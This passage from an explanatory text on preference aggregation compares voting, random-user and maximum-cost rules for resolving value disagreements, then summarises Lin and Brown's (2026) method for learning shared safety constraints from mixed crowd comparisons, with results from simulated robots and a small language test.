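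The objection to voting is that it ignores how much people care. A 60% majority with a faint preference will outvote a 40% minority that considers the result terrible every time the dilemma comes up. Feffer and colleagues discuss drawing one person at random and using that person's weights. The minority would then decide 40% of the disputed cases, and nobody would have a reason to lie about their preferences. Critics say this leaves too much to chance. It could also make two identical cars react differently to the same pedestrian.

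A more protective rule sets each violation's cost at the highest value that any sizeable group assigns to it:

$$C(v) = \max_{g:\,\pi_g \ge m} C_g(v),$$

where $\pi_g$ is the group's share of the population and $m$ is a minimum such as 10%. This helps when a group recognises a harm that others overlook, as may have happened with the image ratings, where groups of Black raters matched the rest of the crowd least well. Violation X would get its full cost of 100. In the 60/40 example, however, the rule is useless if each camp assigns the same high cost to the violation it considers worse, because A and B then tie. It is also the rule most exposed to differences in units, since a group that uses larger numbers for everything will set every cost.

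A vote seems the best default for choosing between two violations because it depends least on assumptions about units. A designer should still separately review the pairs where a large minority considers the winning option grave, and decide openly whether the majority's preference is strong enough to justify choosing that option.

### Safety goals that people share

People who want different things from a machine may still agree on what it must never do. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to learn this shared part from comparisons that also reflect personal goals. They model each user's reward as a personal part plus a shared part, which subtracts a penalty $K$ for every unsafe step. If a trajectory has $L$ steps and the personal reward at each step is at most $R$ in size, the personal rewards of two trajectories differ by at most $2LR$. If $K$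 exceeds $2LR$, every user prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited pooled answers will then also score every safe trajectory above every unsafe one.

The pooled model also learns people's personal goals. Lin and Brown prove that if one type of user supplies a large enough share of the answers, the model ranks all trajectories exactly as that type does. Adding the model's score to the reward for a new task then biases the machine towards those users' goals.

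Their method learns a set of behaviours, or skills, instead. A neural network condenses a batch of comparisons from one user into a few numbers that represent the user's type. This requires knowing which comparisons came from the same user, but not what that user wanted. The method then learns a skill for each type. For a new task, it switches among the skills from moment to moment to maximize task reward. Since each skill should avoid unsafe steps, any combination of them should too.

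Lin and Brown tested two versions in six simulated environments, where robots pursued targets or speeds while avoiding hazards or obeying speed limits. In the table, a task reward of 1 is the score of a method that knows the true safety penalty, and a safety cost of 1 is the result of ignoring safety.

| Method | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus pooled score, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
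| Skills, first version | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Skills, second version | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Task reward plus score from safety-only comparisons | 1.04 | 0.01 |

The skills did better than the pooled score on average, but in two of the six environments the pooled score earned more reward and was just as safe. The advantage was clearer when one user goal supplied ten times as much data as the others. The skill method's average reward and cost then worsened by less than 0.02, versus at least 0.1 for the pooled score. The last row suggests that researchers should ask about safety separately when they can.

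In a small language test, two types of user supplied 80% and 20% of the comparisons. Both types preferred safe answers to harmful ones but ranked the safe answers differently. On new tasks that matched neither ranking, the skill method never chose a harmful answer and earned a task reward of 0.75. Optimizing only for task reward earned 0.95, with a safety cost of 0.24.

In these tests, a program generated the choices from known rewards, and no people took part. When Lin and Brown flipped some of the labels at random, the robots became less safe. The method also assumes that everyone agrees on which steps are unsafe, and it applies the same penalty to each of them, so it can't show that one kind of violation is worse than another. In the 60/40 example, people disagree about safety itself, so there is no shared judgement of A and B to recover.
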